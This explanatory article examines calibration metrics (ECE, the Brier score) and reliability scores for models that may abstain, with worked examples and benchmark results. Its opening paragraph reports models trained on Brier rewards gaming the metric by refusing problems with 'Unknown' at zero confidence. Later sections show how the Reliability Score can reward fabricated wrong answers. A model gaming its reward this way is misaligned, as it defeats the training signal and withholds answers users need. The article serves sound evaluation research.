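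Uncertainty is greatest at an accuracy of 50%, so a model can also lower its Brier score by getting more answers wrong. If it is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0, both its Brier score and its ECE are 0. Tan and colleagues observed something close to this when they trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to state its confidence while solving problems. The model got 95.4% of the easiest problems in one mathematics collection right when they rewarded only correct answers, but 0.03% when they rewarded only a good Brier score. In some training runs, models stopped attempting the problems and gave replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

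### What forecasters call reliability

Weather forecasters call Murphy's calibration term "reliability". Bröcker's definition of a reliable forecast is the definition of calibration given above.

The reliability score of an answer-or-abstain test doesn't use confidence values. A model that always states 42% confidence and is right 42% of the time would be perfectly reliable in the forecasting sense, but would do badly on any reliability score with a substantial penalty for errors. A reader who knows the forecasting term could easily mistake a high reliability score for evidence of calibration.

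Murphy's reliability term is also confusing because it measures error, so a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability of 0 and a higher number is worse. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), on prediction tournaments, and *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) both still use "reliability" for the calibration part of the Brier score.

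Machine-learning researchers have also adopted the forecasters' "reliability diagram", which *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Robert Winkler. It plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The two are equal on the diagonal, which *Skill and reliability of seasonal forecasts for the Chinese energy sector* (2017) labels "perfect reliability". ECE is the average vertical distance from each bin's point to the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

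The diagram shows what ECE leaves out. In the worked example, the points lie below the diagonal at 0.9, on it at 0.6 and above it at 0.3, so the model's confidence values are too extreme at both ends. OpenAI published such curves for GPT-4 in 2023. Hu and colleagues found that no major model release since then had explicitly evaluated calibration.

### How the choice of bins changes the result

ECE depends on how the evaluator forms the bins. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked GPT-5.2 to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They calculated ECE in several ways from the same answers and ratings.

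| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 10 of equal width | 0.082 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.095 |
| 20 of equal width | 0.102 |
| 10 with equal numbers of answers | 0.051 |

The highest figure is twice the lowest, so a published ECE of 0.05 for one model and 0.10 for another may reflect different bins rather than different calibration.

The results vary this much partly because models use few confidence values. For each of the six main models that Dai and Wang tested, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of the ratings. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its answers. Most equal-width bins are therefore almost empty, and the result depends heavily on which of the common values share a bin.

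Putting different confidence values in the same bin can hide errors, because overconfidence in some answers offsets underconfidence in others. In the worked case, a single bin for all 100 answers would give an ECE of 0.03, the size of the signed gap, instead of 0.07. Splitting bins can never lower the ECE for a given set of answers. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins splits each bin in two, so the figure for GPT-5.2 could only stay the same or rise.

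Sakai's *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence* shows that this kind of cancellation can even improve the score when a system becomes more confident in a wrong answer. In his example, a system answers nine questions, and the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence into three bins of three. The lowest bin contains two right answers and one wrong one, all with a confidence of 0.4. Raising the wrong answer's confidence to 0.6 should count against the system. But the bin was underconfident on average, so the change brings its mean confidence closer to its accuracy, and the ECE falls from 0.178 to 0.156.

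Grouping the nine answers by their exact confidence values removes this anomaly by raising the ECE to 0.244. Exact grouping is often practical for written confidence. Each model in Dai and Wang's main experiment used only 15 to 28 different values, though an evaluator would still have to merge the rare ones.

It also ensures that the three parts of the Brier score add up exactly to the full score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that if a bin contains different forecast values, the evaluator must include two more terms for the variation within bins to recover the full score. In their example with sea temperature forecasts, the three parts added up to as much as 25% more than the true score when there were few bins.

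### Small samples make ECE too high

Splitting the answers into many small groups causes a different problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a group of answers a confidence of 0.5, the share correct will still usually differ from 50% by chance. The average difference is about 12 percentage points for a group of 10 answers, 4 points for 100 and 1.3 points for 1,000. ECE ignores the direction of each difference, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

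The ECE of 0.07 in the worked case is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, 30 a confidence of 0.6 and 20 a confidence of 0.3, its measured ECE would still average about 0.05.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that, for a squared version of ECE, this bias becomes negligible only when the number of bins is small compared with the number of answers. The paper cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many answers would call for twice as many bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a rule based on the logarithm of the sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers. Neither rule removes the tradeoff between wide bins, which hide errors, and narrow bins, which add noise.

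### ECE ignores the cost of mistakes

A gap of 0.1 counts the same in ECE wherever it occurs, but its effect depends on the threshold for answering. In the worked case, the model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, but only 80% of them are right. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.75, so the model should still answer these questions and the miscalibration does no harm. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.9, and a model that answers based on its confidence loses an average of one point per question.

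The 20 answers with a confidence of 0.3 have an equally large gap in the other direction, since 40% of them are right. At penalties of 3 and 9, the model should withhold them anyway. At a penalty of 0.5, the threshold is one third, so the model would withhold these answers even though they would earn an average of 0.1 points each.

For uses where large errors matter most, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. This prevents a large gap from being hidden by averaging, but the worst bin may contain so few examples that its gap is mostly chance. Maximum calibration error doesn't account for the threshold either.

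### What the alternatives repair

Several other measures fix some of these weaknesses.

| Measure | What it improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-mass bins | No bin is empty or nearly empty | The number of bins matters, and errors can cancel within a bin |
| Smooth calibration error | There are no bin edges to choose | Nearby errors can cancel, and constant confidence can score 0 |
| Brier score | It needs no bins, and it penalizes uninformative confidence | It mixes calibration with resolution and accuracy |

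Equal-mass bins contain equal numbers of answers and work best when confidence takes many different values. When GPT-5.2 gives 42% of its answers the same rating, at least three of ten equal-mass bins contain only that rating, and the evaluator has to divide identical values between them arbitrarily. The evaluator also has to choose the number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that adds bins for as long as accuracy rises steadily from the lowest bin to the highest.

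Smooth calibration error replaces bins with a weighted average. At each confidence level, it averages the difference between correctness and confidence over all answers, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a version that automatically sets how quickly the weight falls as confidence becomes less similar. An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty of the smooth calibration error by recalculating it on many random resamples of the graded answers. *V-ECE* (2026) instead trains a classifier to estimate accuracy from confidence. For ordinary ECE, the classifier only has to identify correctly whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level.

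None of these estimates of calibration error shows whether confidence is informative. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, assigning every prediction the same confidence gave a very low error of 0.0018 with equal-width bins, equal-mass bins and smoothing alike.

The Brier score does detect it. It also avoids the anomaly in Sakai's example, because raising the confidence of a wrong answer always makes the score worse. But the Brier score alone can't show whether a model scored well through calibration, resolution or accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend always reporting a measure such as the Brier score alongside the calibration error.

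## What reliability scores measure

Forecasters use "reliability" for the calibration part of the Brier score, but researchers who test language models use the word in at least three other ways. They may call a model reliable if it gives few wrong answers when it may abstain, answers a question correctly every time they repeat it, or does well on a composite of several measures. Scores for tests that allow abstention measure the first of these three.

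### Two other meanings

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of easy questions such as school arithmetic and simple logic puzzles. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the exam repeats each question many times and gives credit only if the model answers correctly every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with just over 92%. When one correct answer among the attempts was enough for credit, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

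Some reliability scores give credit only if a model answers a question correctly on every repeated attempt, which makes small error rates easier to see. If a model has a 99% chance of answering correctly and its attempts are independent, it has about a 90% chance of getting ten in a row right. Abstaining earns no credit under this rule, so the score doesn't measure whether a model abstains when it should.

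Composite scores can include calibration directly. The Composite Reliability Score, which Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026) propose in *Beyond Hallucinations*, is the average of three parts, each between 0 and 1. One is the share of its accuracy that a model keeps when the researchers add typing errors or reword the questions. Another is discrimination, rescaled so that guessing gives 0. The calibration part is

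1 − ECE / (largest ECE among the models tested).

The part of the score based on expected calibration error (ECE) depends on which other models are in the comparison. A model with an ECE of 0.03 scores 0.5 on this part if the worst model has an ECE of 0.06, and 0.75 if the worst has 0.12. The published scores also don't always match the formula, which averages three parts. Falcon-7B's parts are 0, 0.51 and 0.41, which average 0.31, but its published score is 0.52. Two other low-ranked models also have published scores higher than the formula gives.

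The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a different composite, the Decision Score, in an index for models that make decisions about documents and other material. A right answer scores above 50 out of 100 and a wrong one below 50, and the model's confidence moves the score up or down within each half. Good results on either composite therefore reflect, at least partly, the model's confidence.

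### One test, five scores

The model in the earlier example gets 45 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 40. Suppose it would have got 10 of those 40 right if forced to answer, for a total of 55 right and 45 wrong. The table shows five scores for this model, the same model answering everything, and a model that always abstains. C, W and A are the numbers of correct, wrong and abstained questions, and N is their total.

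| Score | Formula | Answers 60 | Answers all 100 | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective accuracy | C/(C + W) | 0.75 | 0.55 | Undefined |
| Correct minus L times wrong, with L = 1 | (C − W)/N | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Effective Reliability, with a cost of 10 | (C − 10W)/N | −1.05 | −3.95 | 0 |
| Reliability Score | C/N + (A/N)(1 − A/N) | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0 |
| F1_rel | Combines two F1 scores | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |

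Selective accuracy does not count the questions a model declined. A model that answers one question out of 100 and gets it right scores a perfect 1, so the figure means little unless coverage is also reported.

The second score subtracts L for each wrong answer, so a model that never abstains scores below 0 if its accuracy is below the threshold for that penalty. When every answer is either right or wrong, this score is the same as Effective Reliability, which Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, where answers can also be partly right.

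*Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Reliability Score, and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) introduces F1_rel. A model that always abstains gets 0 on both, which is the lowest possible score. A model that answers every question wrongly also gets 0 on the Reliability Score. With a penalty of 10 per error, by contrast, always abstaining gives the best result in the table.

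### Learning when to answer questions about images

Whitehead and colleagues worked on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. One use is to help people with visual impairments, who often can't check the answer themselves. Models at the time answered every question.

Whitehead and colleagues let a model abstain by attaching a confidence to each answer and withholding answers whose confidence was below a cutoff. They compared three sources of confidence. The simplest was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. The second was the same probability after vector scaling, a recalibration method that adjusts the raw score of each possible answer separately. The third, which they called the Selector, was a small network trained to use the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer to predict how correct the answer was.

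Ten people had answered each question, and a model's answer received full or partial credit depending on how many of them agreed with it. The penalty applied only to answers that matched none of theirs. For each penalty size, Whitehead and colleagues chose the cutoff with the highest Effective Reliability on validation questions, then applied it to about 106,000 test questions. These are the results for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of their four models, multiplied by 100.

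| How the model chose what to answer | Cost 1 | Cost 10 | Cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered everything | 47.7 | −153.3 | −2,162.8 |
| Its own probability | 54.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| Probability after vector scaling | 55.0 | 23.2 | 5.3 |
| Selector | 55.5 | 25.9 | 8.0 |
| Perfect abstention | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

A model that abstains perfectly declines exactly the questions it would get entirely wrong. It incurs no penalties and keeps all its credit, so its Effective Reliability equals its ordinary accuracy, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The Selector fell far short of this. As the penalty rose from 1 to 10 to 100, the model using it answered 79%, 40%, and 11% of the questions, respectively.

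With a penalty of 100 for each wrong answer, one correct answer that the benchmark marks wrong cancels the credit from a hundred right ones. Whitehead and colleagues therefore checked the penalised answers by hand. About 93% were wrong, and rescoring the rest didn't change the ranking of the three methods.

An appendix table also gives ECE before and after vector scaling, alongside Effective Reliability at a cost of 10.

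| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Effective Reliability before | Effective Reliability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.170 | 0.094 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| ViLBERT | 0.146 | 0.112 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| VisualBERT | 0.146 | 0.117 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| CLIP-ViL | 0.197 | 0.152 | 21.9 | 23.2 |

Recalibration improved both measures within each model. Whitehead and colleagues concluded that better calibration can help a model choose which questions to answer, provided the recalibration method can change the order of the confidence values.

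Between models, however, ECE and Effective Reliability gave opposite rankings. After recalibration, Pythia had the best ECE and the worst Effective Reliability, CLIP-ViL had the worst ECE and the best Effective Reliability, and the other two models also switched order. The rankings were also opposite at costs of 1 and 100.

Accuracy probably explains much of this. Effective Reliability rewards right answers, while ECE doesn't, and CLIP-ViL earned 70% of the available credit when it answered everything, compared with 65% for Pythia. Four models are also a small sample, and Whitehead and colleagues marked answers differently for the two measures. For ECE, they counted only the most common human answer as correct and gave no partial credit.

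### When a wrong answer raises the score

Xu and colleagues wanted a score that would discourage both errors and excessive caution. They started with accuracy, C/N, and truthfulness, (C + A)/N, which is the share of questions that the model doesn't get wrong. Their general score is a weighted average of the two:

α × truthfulness + (1 − α) × accuracy = (C + αA)/N.

With a fixed α, this rewards abstention instead of punishing errors, as Moon's prompt did, and the threshold for answering is α.

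For their overall Reliability Score, however, Xu and colleagues set α to the share of questions that the model answers. The intention was to push a model that abstains often towards answering, and a model that answers nearly everything towards caution. If a is the share of questions on which the model abstains, α is 1 − a and the score becomes

accuracy + a(1 − a).

The second term is a bonus for abstaining. It peaks at 0.25 when the model abstains on half the questions, and falls to 0 when the model abstains on none or all of them.

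Because of this bonus, the threshold for answering a question depends on how often the model abstains on the others. On a large test, answering one more question raises the score if the chance of being right is above 1 − 2a. For a model that abstains on 25% of questions, that threshold is 0.5. In the example with 40 abstentions it is about 0.2, so an answer with a 30% chance of being right would raise the score. Above 50% abstention the threshold is negative, and even an answer that is certain to be wrong raises the score.

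An and Xu criticised the Reliability Score for encouraging hallucination, in which a model makes up false answers. In their example, every question is unanswerable. A model that abstains on all of them scores 0, while one that abstains on half and makes up answers to the rest scores 0.25.

Few tests consist entirely of unanswerable questions, but the fault also affects ordinary tests. A model with 20 right answers, no wrong ones and 80 abstentions scores 0.36. If it instead answered 30 of the declined questions wrongly, its score would rise to 0.45. An and Xu are right about such cases, but when a model abstains on fewer than half the questions, turning an abstention into a wrong answer lowers the score.

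The problem appears even in the results that Xu and colleagues used to support their training method. They trained Llama 2 Chat, a small open model, to prefer abstention on questions that it kept getting wrong. On arithmetic problems, wrong answers fell from 59.4% to 11.9%, while right answers fell only from 36.1% to 31.9%. The Reliability Score rose from 40.4 to 56.5 out of 100, a large improvement on almost any view of reliability. But the trained model abstained on 56.2% of the problems, slightly above the rate at which replacing abstentions with wrong answers starts to raise the score. Replacing 6.2 percentage points of abstention with wrong answers would have raised its score to 56.9.

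On school mathematics problems from outside the training set, the choice of score matters more. The trained model got 17.0% right and 40.4% wrong, and had the highest Reliability Score of the six methods Xu and colleagues compared. With a penalty of 1 for each error, all six methods would have scored below zero, which is worse than declining every problem.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

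An and Xu designed F1_rel for training methods that teach a model to abstain. They first test the original model, labeling the questions it gets right "known" and those it gets wrong "unknown". After training, the model should still answer the known questions correctly and abstain on the unknown ones.

The example of 45 right, 15 wrong and 40 abstained could split like this, if the original model got 55 questions right:

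| Original model's result | Now right | Now wrong | Now abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (known) | N1 = 45 | N2 = 0 | N3 = 10 |
| Wrong (unknown) | – | N4 = 15 | N5 = 30 |

An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. For answering, precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of known questions that it still answers correctly. For abstaining, precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, and recall is the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains. This gives

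F1_ans = 2N1/(2N1 + 2N2 + N3 + N4) = 90/115 = 0.78

F1_abs = 2N5/(2N5 + N3 + N4) = 60/85 = 0.71.

F1_rel is the harmonic mean of F1_ans and F1_abs, which here is 0.74. A model that always abstains has an F1_ans of 0, and one that never abstains has an F1_abs of 0, so both get an F1_rel of 0.

Unlike the other scores, F1_rel can't be calculated from the three counts alone. If the original model had got 70 questions right instead of 55, the trained model would have declined 25 known questions and 15 unknown ones. Its F1_rel would be 0.53, even though it would still have 45 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. So F1_rel is not strictly a reliability score as defined here. The extra information about the original model is valuable because it shows whether the trained model declined the questions it should have declined.

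Each model's F1_rel depends on its own list of known questions, which also limits how well the score can compare models. An and Xu trained a Llama model and a Qwen model with the same method and tested them on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Llama had higher accuracy (61.7% against 51.3%) but a lower F1_rel (70.8 against 81.1 out of 100). They take this as a sign that a model can know more and still be a worse judge of what it knows. But someone choosing between the two models can't tell from F1_rel which will give more right answers or fewer wrong ones.

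The scheme's blank cell for "unknown" questions answered correctly is another weakness, because training can teach a model new answers. On the kind of question used in training, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, so it must have answered some "unknown" questions correctly.

F1_rel also doesn't handle An and Xu's own counterexample as they suggest. The example has only unanswerable questions, so there are no known questions to get right. By their formula, F1_rel is undefined for the model that abstains on everything and 0 for the one that guesses half the time. The scores An and Xu report, 1 and 0.67, use F1_abs alone. Their criticism of the Reliability Score still holds, but the example doesn't show that F1_rel solves the problem.

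### How the penalty changes a ranking

Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, using penalties of 1 and 2, to show how the size of the penalty affects a ranking. The table gives percentages of all questions, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
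| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |
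| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o is second of the eight on accuracy but sixth at a penalty of 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which got only 5.1% of the questions right. OpenAI's o1-preview is first both on accuracy and at a penalty of 1, but fifth at a penalty of 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes the lead at a penalty of about 1.15, then Claude 3 Sonnet takes it at about 1.4 and still leads at 2.

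Claude 3 Sonnet scores highest at a penalty of 2 because it gave fewer answers, and at that penalty the average answer from any of these models loses marks. Its lead doesn't come from choosing well what to answer, since only 23% of its answers were right, against 47% of o1-preview's. Always abstaining beats all eight models at penalties of 1 and 2. Even at a penalty of 1, a model must get half its answers right to break even, and none did.

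Under the Reliability Score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would rank first on the same counts with 0.52, just ahead of o1-preview with 0.51, and a model that always abstains would rank last with 0. The choice of score can therefore move such a model from first place to last.

Rescoring old replies doesn't show how the models would have responded if they had been told the penalty. If told the penalty was 2, o1-preview might have abstained more often and kept its lead.

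### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis runs a widely reported test of this kind, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The first version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models have no search tools. The prompt states that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't specify a confidence threshold.

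A grading model sorts each reply into one of four categories: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the exact answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct. The main score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

This is the penalty score with L = 1, multiplied by 100. Partially correct answers and abstentions both count as 0. The example model would score 30. A model that always abstains scores 0, and so does one that answers every question and gets half right and half wrong.

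At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so a model that always abstained would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that no model came close to always abstaining, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, although it was less accurate (36%) than GPT-5 and Grok 4 (both 39%).

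Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it doesn't give the right one. This differs from the share of its answers that are wrong, which the name might suggest. In the example, 15 of the 60 answers are wrong, or 25%, but the model failed to give the right answer to 55 questions, so its hallucination rate is 15/55, or 27%. The two can differ far more. If a model answers 100 questions and gets one wrong, 1% of its answers are wrong but its hallucination rate is 100%. A model that always abstains has a rate of 0.

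At launch, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and had an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16%, less than half of GPT-5's, but it ranked higher, with an index of about −6, because its hallucination rate was 26%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the test with its Intelligence Index v5, a composite measure of what models can do. The update removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. The test now has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index and 1 minus the hallucination rate for another 5%, in place of the test's combined score. A model that always abstained would get the full 5% for its hallucination rate but nothing for accuracy.

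The combined score on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is called Net Score. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Net Score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so easier questions don't explain the improvement since 2025.

These two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is above 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's leading Net Score therefore reflects mainly how much it knows, rather than how often it abstains when it doesn't know. With a penalty of 9 per error, the same results would give it a score of about −29, well below the 0 it would get by always abstaining.

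### No confidence number enters the scores

Jackson and colleagues say that AA-Omniscience measures "knowledge calibration", and they attribute Claude 4.1 Opus's lead in 2025 to stronger calibration. But models taking the test are never asked for a confidence number, and neither the index nor the hallucination rate uses one.

Selective accuracy, the penalty score, Effective Reliability, the Reliability Score and F1_rel also depend only on a model's answers and abstentions. Confidence can influence which questions a model answers, as it did for Whitehead and colleagues, but it does not otherwise affect these scores. An and Xu had their models write "sure" or "unsure" after each answer and counted every "unsure" as an abstention. If the example model attached a confidence of 0.75 to each of its 60 answers, its ECE on them would be 0. If it attached 0.99 instead, its ECE would be 0.24, but all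 five scores would stay the same.

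## Why a higher reliability score does not imply calibrated confidence

Changing the example model's stated confidence altered its expected calibration error (ECE) but none of its reliability scores. Four premises explain why this can happen with any model.

1. A reliability score depends only on the numbers of correct, wrong and abstained questions.
2. For a given test and grader, a model's answers and its decisions to abstain determine those numbers.
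3. A model's stated confidence can change while its answers and its decisions to abstain stay the same.
4. Calibration depends on the stated confidence.

Two models can therefore have the same score but differ in ECE by as much as 1, the largest difference possible. On any set of graded answers, a model's ECE is 0 if it gives each answer a confidence equal to its selective accuracy, and 1 if it gives every right answer a confidence of 0 and every wrong answer a confidence of 1. This is true whether the score is high or low, so a higher score doesn't imply better calibration.

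The first, second and fourth premises follow from the definitions. In *Trust, or Don't Predict*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025) make the first premise a criticism of selective accuracy, which treats a prediction barely above the threshold like one with near-certain confidence. The argument doesn't cover composite scores that include ECE, because they use more than the three counts.

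An evaluator can change a model's confidence values after it has answered, so the third premise can hold even if the model's confidence and its choices come from the same source. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, changed these values for seven open models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. Grimbly first measured what share of the questions each model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its own error rate in English. The average was only 7.6%. Platt scaling, which adjusts each confidence value using a curve fitted to graded answers, then cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the models could still answer only 7.5% of the questions used for this check.

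### Two models that know equally much

Suppose two models would each get 42 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all. When a model declines a question, the evaluator asks again and records the model's best guess, called a forced answer, and its confidence in that guess.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 40, at confidence 0.75 | 50, at confidence 0.99 |
| Right among those | 30 (75%) | 42 (84%) |
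| Questions declined | 60, at confidence 0.2 | 50, at confidence 0.01 |
| Right if forced | 12 (20%) | 0 |
| Score at a penalty of 1 | 20 | 34 |
| ECE on answered questions | 0 | 0.15 |
| ECE on all questions | 0 | 0.08 |
| Brier score on all questions | 0.171 | 0.0785 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident, yet B answers more questions, gets a larger share of them right, and has a reliability score 14 points higher. Anyone who used the reliability score to measure calibration would wrongly conclude that B is better calibrated.

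B also has the better Brier score, because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one is 0.93 for B and 0.77 for A. B's resolution is 0.1764 and A's is 0.0726, a difference much larger than B's calibration term of 0.0113.

B's overconfidence does not lower its score at a penalty of 1, because its stated confidence (0.99) and its accuracy (0.84) are both above the threshold of 0.5. At a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.9. If both models decide by their stated confidence, A declines everything and scores 0, while B still answers its 50 questions and scores 42 − 72 = −30. B loses points at any penalty between 5.25 and 99, because the threshold is then above its accuracy but below its stated confidence.

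A reader who sees the confidence values can make the same mistake even if the test uses a penalty of 1. Someone who prints only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would print all 50 of B's answers, including 8 wrong ones, and none of A's.

### Good calibration does not imply a good score

Better calibration does not imply a higher reliability score either. If B gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.42, its ECE on all questions would fall from 0.08 to 0. But if it used that confidence to decide whether to answer, it would decline every question at a penalty of 1, and its score would drop from 34 to 0. At a penalty of 0.5, where the threshold is one third, it would answer every question and score 42 − 29 = 13, compared with 25 for A and 38 for B with its original confidence.

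If a model is calibrated on all the questions, including those it declines, and uses its stated confidence to decide whether to answer, its expected score at any penalty is at least 0, the score for declining everything. This is because it gives only answers whose chance of being right reaches the threshold. Model A has this guarantee, but model B doesn't. How far above 0 a calibrated model scores depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

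### What recalibration can repair

An evaluator can easily correct B's miscalibration by replacing its confidence values of 0.99 with 0.84 and 0.01 with 0, which brings its ECE to 0. B then still scores 34 points at a penalty of 1 and abstains at a penalty of 9.

A's weakness is harder to fix. Ten of its wrong answers have the same confidence as 30 right ones, and 12 of its right answers have the same confidence as 48 wrong ones. Recalibration can't separate them, because answers that had the same confidence before will have the same confidence afterwards.

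Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure this weakness with what they call the selective classification gap. They compare a model with an ideal version of itself that gives the same answers but ranks every right one above every wrong one. If the model's accuracy on all questions is a, the ideal version's selective accuracy at coverage c is

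1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

The gap is this ideal figure minus the model's actual selective accuracy at the same coverage. A is perfectly calibrated, but when it answers 40% of the questions, the ideal is 1 and A achieves 0.75, so its gap is 0.25. B is overconfident, but at its chosen coverage of 50% it achieves the ideal of 0.42/0.5 = 0.84, so it has no gap.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

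- Noise: some cases are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would get them wrong.
- Approximation error: the model makes mistakes that a better classifier would avoid.
- Ranking error: the model answers the wrong cases. This term is the average chance of being right on the best share c of cases, minus the average on the share the model actually answers.
- Sampling error: a finite test gives an imprecise estimate. This term shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases.
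- Everything else, mainly imperfect training and test data that differ from the training data.

Recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence values can't reduce the ranking error. At any given coverage, the model still answers the same cases, so its selective accuracy and gap stay the same. Such recalibration also can't reduce the approximation error as Rabanser and Papernot define it, although they say it does. Under their definition, that error depends only on the model's answers and on which cases it accepts, and recalibration changes neither.

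*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) correctly states that selective accuracy doesn't change under strictly increasing transformations of confidence. Transformations that don't strictly preserve the order of answers can change selective accuracy. For example, a method that sorts answers into bins and gives each bin one value creates ties, and the model then has to choose among the tied answers at random. This can improve calibration while worsening the ranking.

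Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two options. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one answer has a clear lead over two equally weak rivals, and another is almost level with one rival and far ahead of the other. Their confidence values are 0.576 and 0.512. Dividing the raw scores by 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. Such reversals require a particular pattern of scores, so they usually have little effect.

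Rabanser and Papernot's experiments agree with the theory. They trained three image classifiers of different sizes on pictures in 100 categories and compared several sources of confidence. Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but barely changed the gap averaged over all levels of coverage. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changes which images get low confidence. They found the same contrast in a smaller test on multiple-choice questions, using five fine-tuned copies of the language model Gemma 3 4B.

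To improve a ranking, a method needs information that the confidence value doesn't contain. In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) used a model that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The model was right 94% of the time when it chose "follows", 91% when it chose "contradicts" and 76% when it chose "neither". A second model that took the chosen label into account cut the average error rate over all levels of coverage from 7.4% to 3.9%. On sentences from other sources, it cut the rate only from 53.6% to 52.4%.

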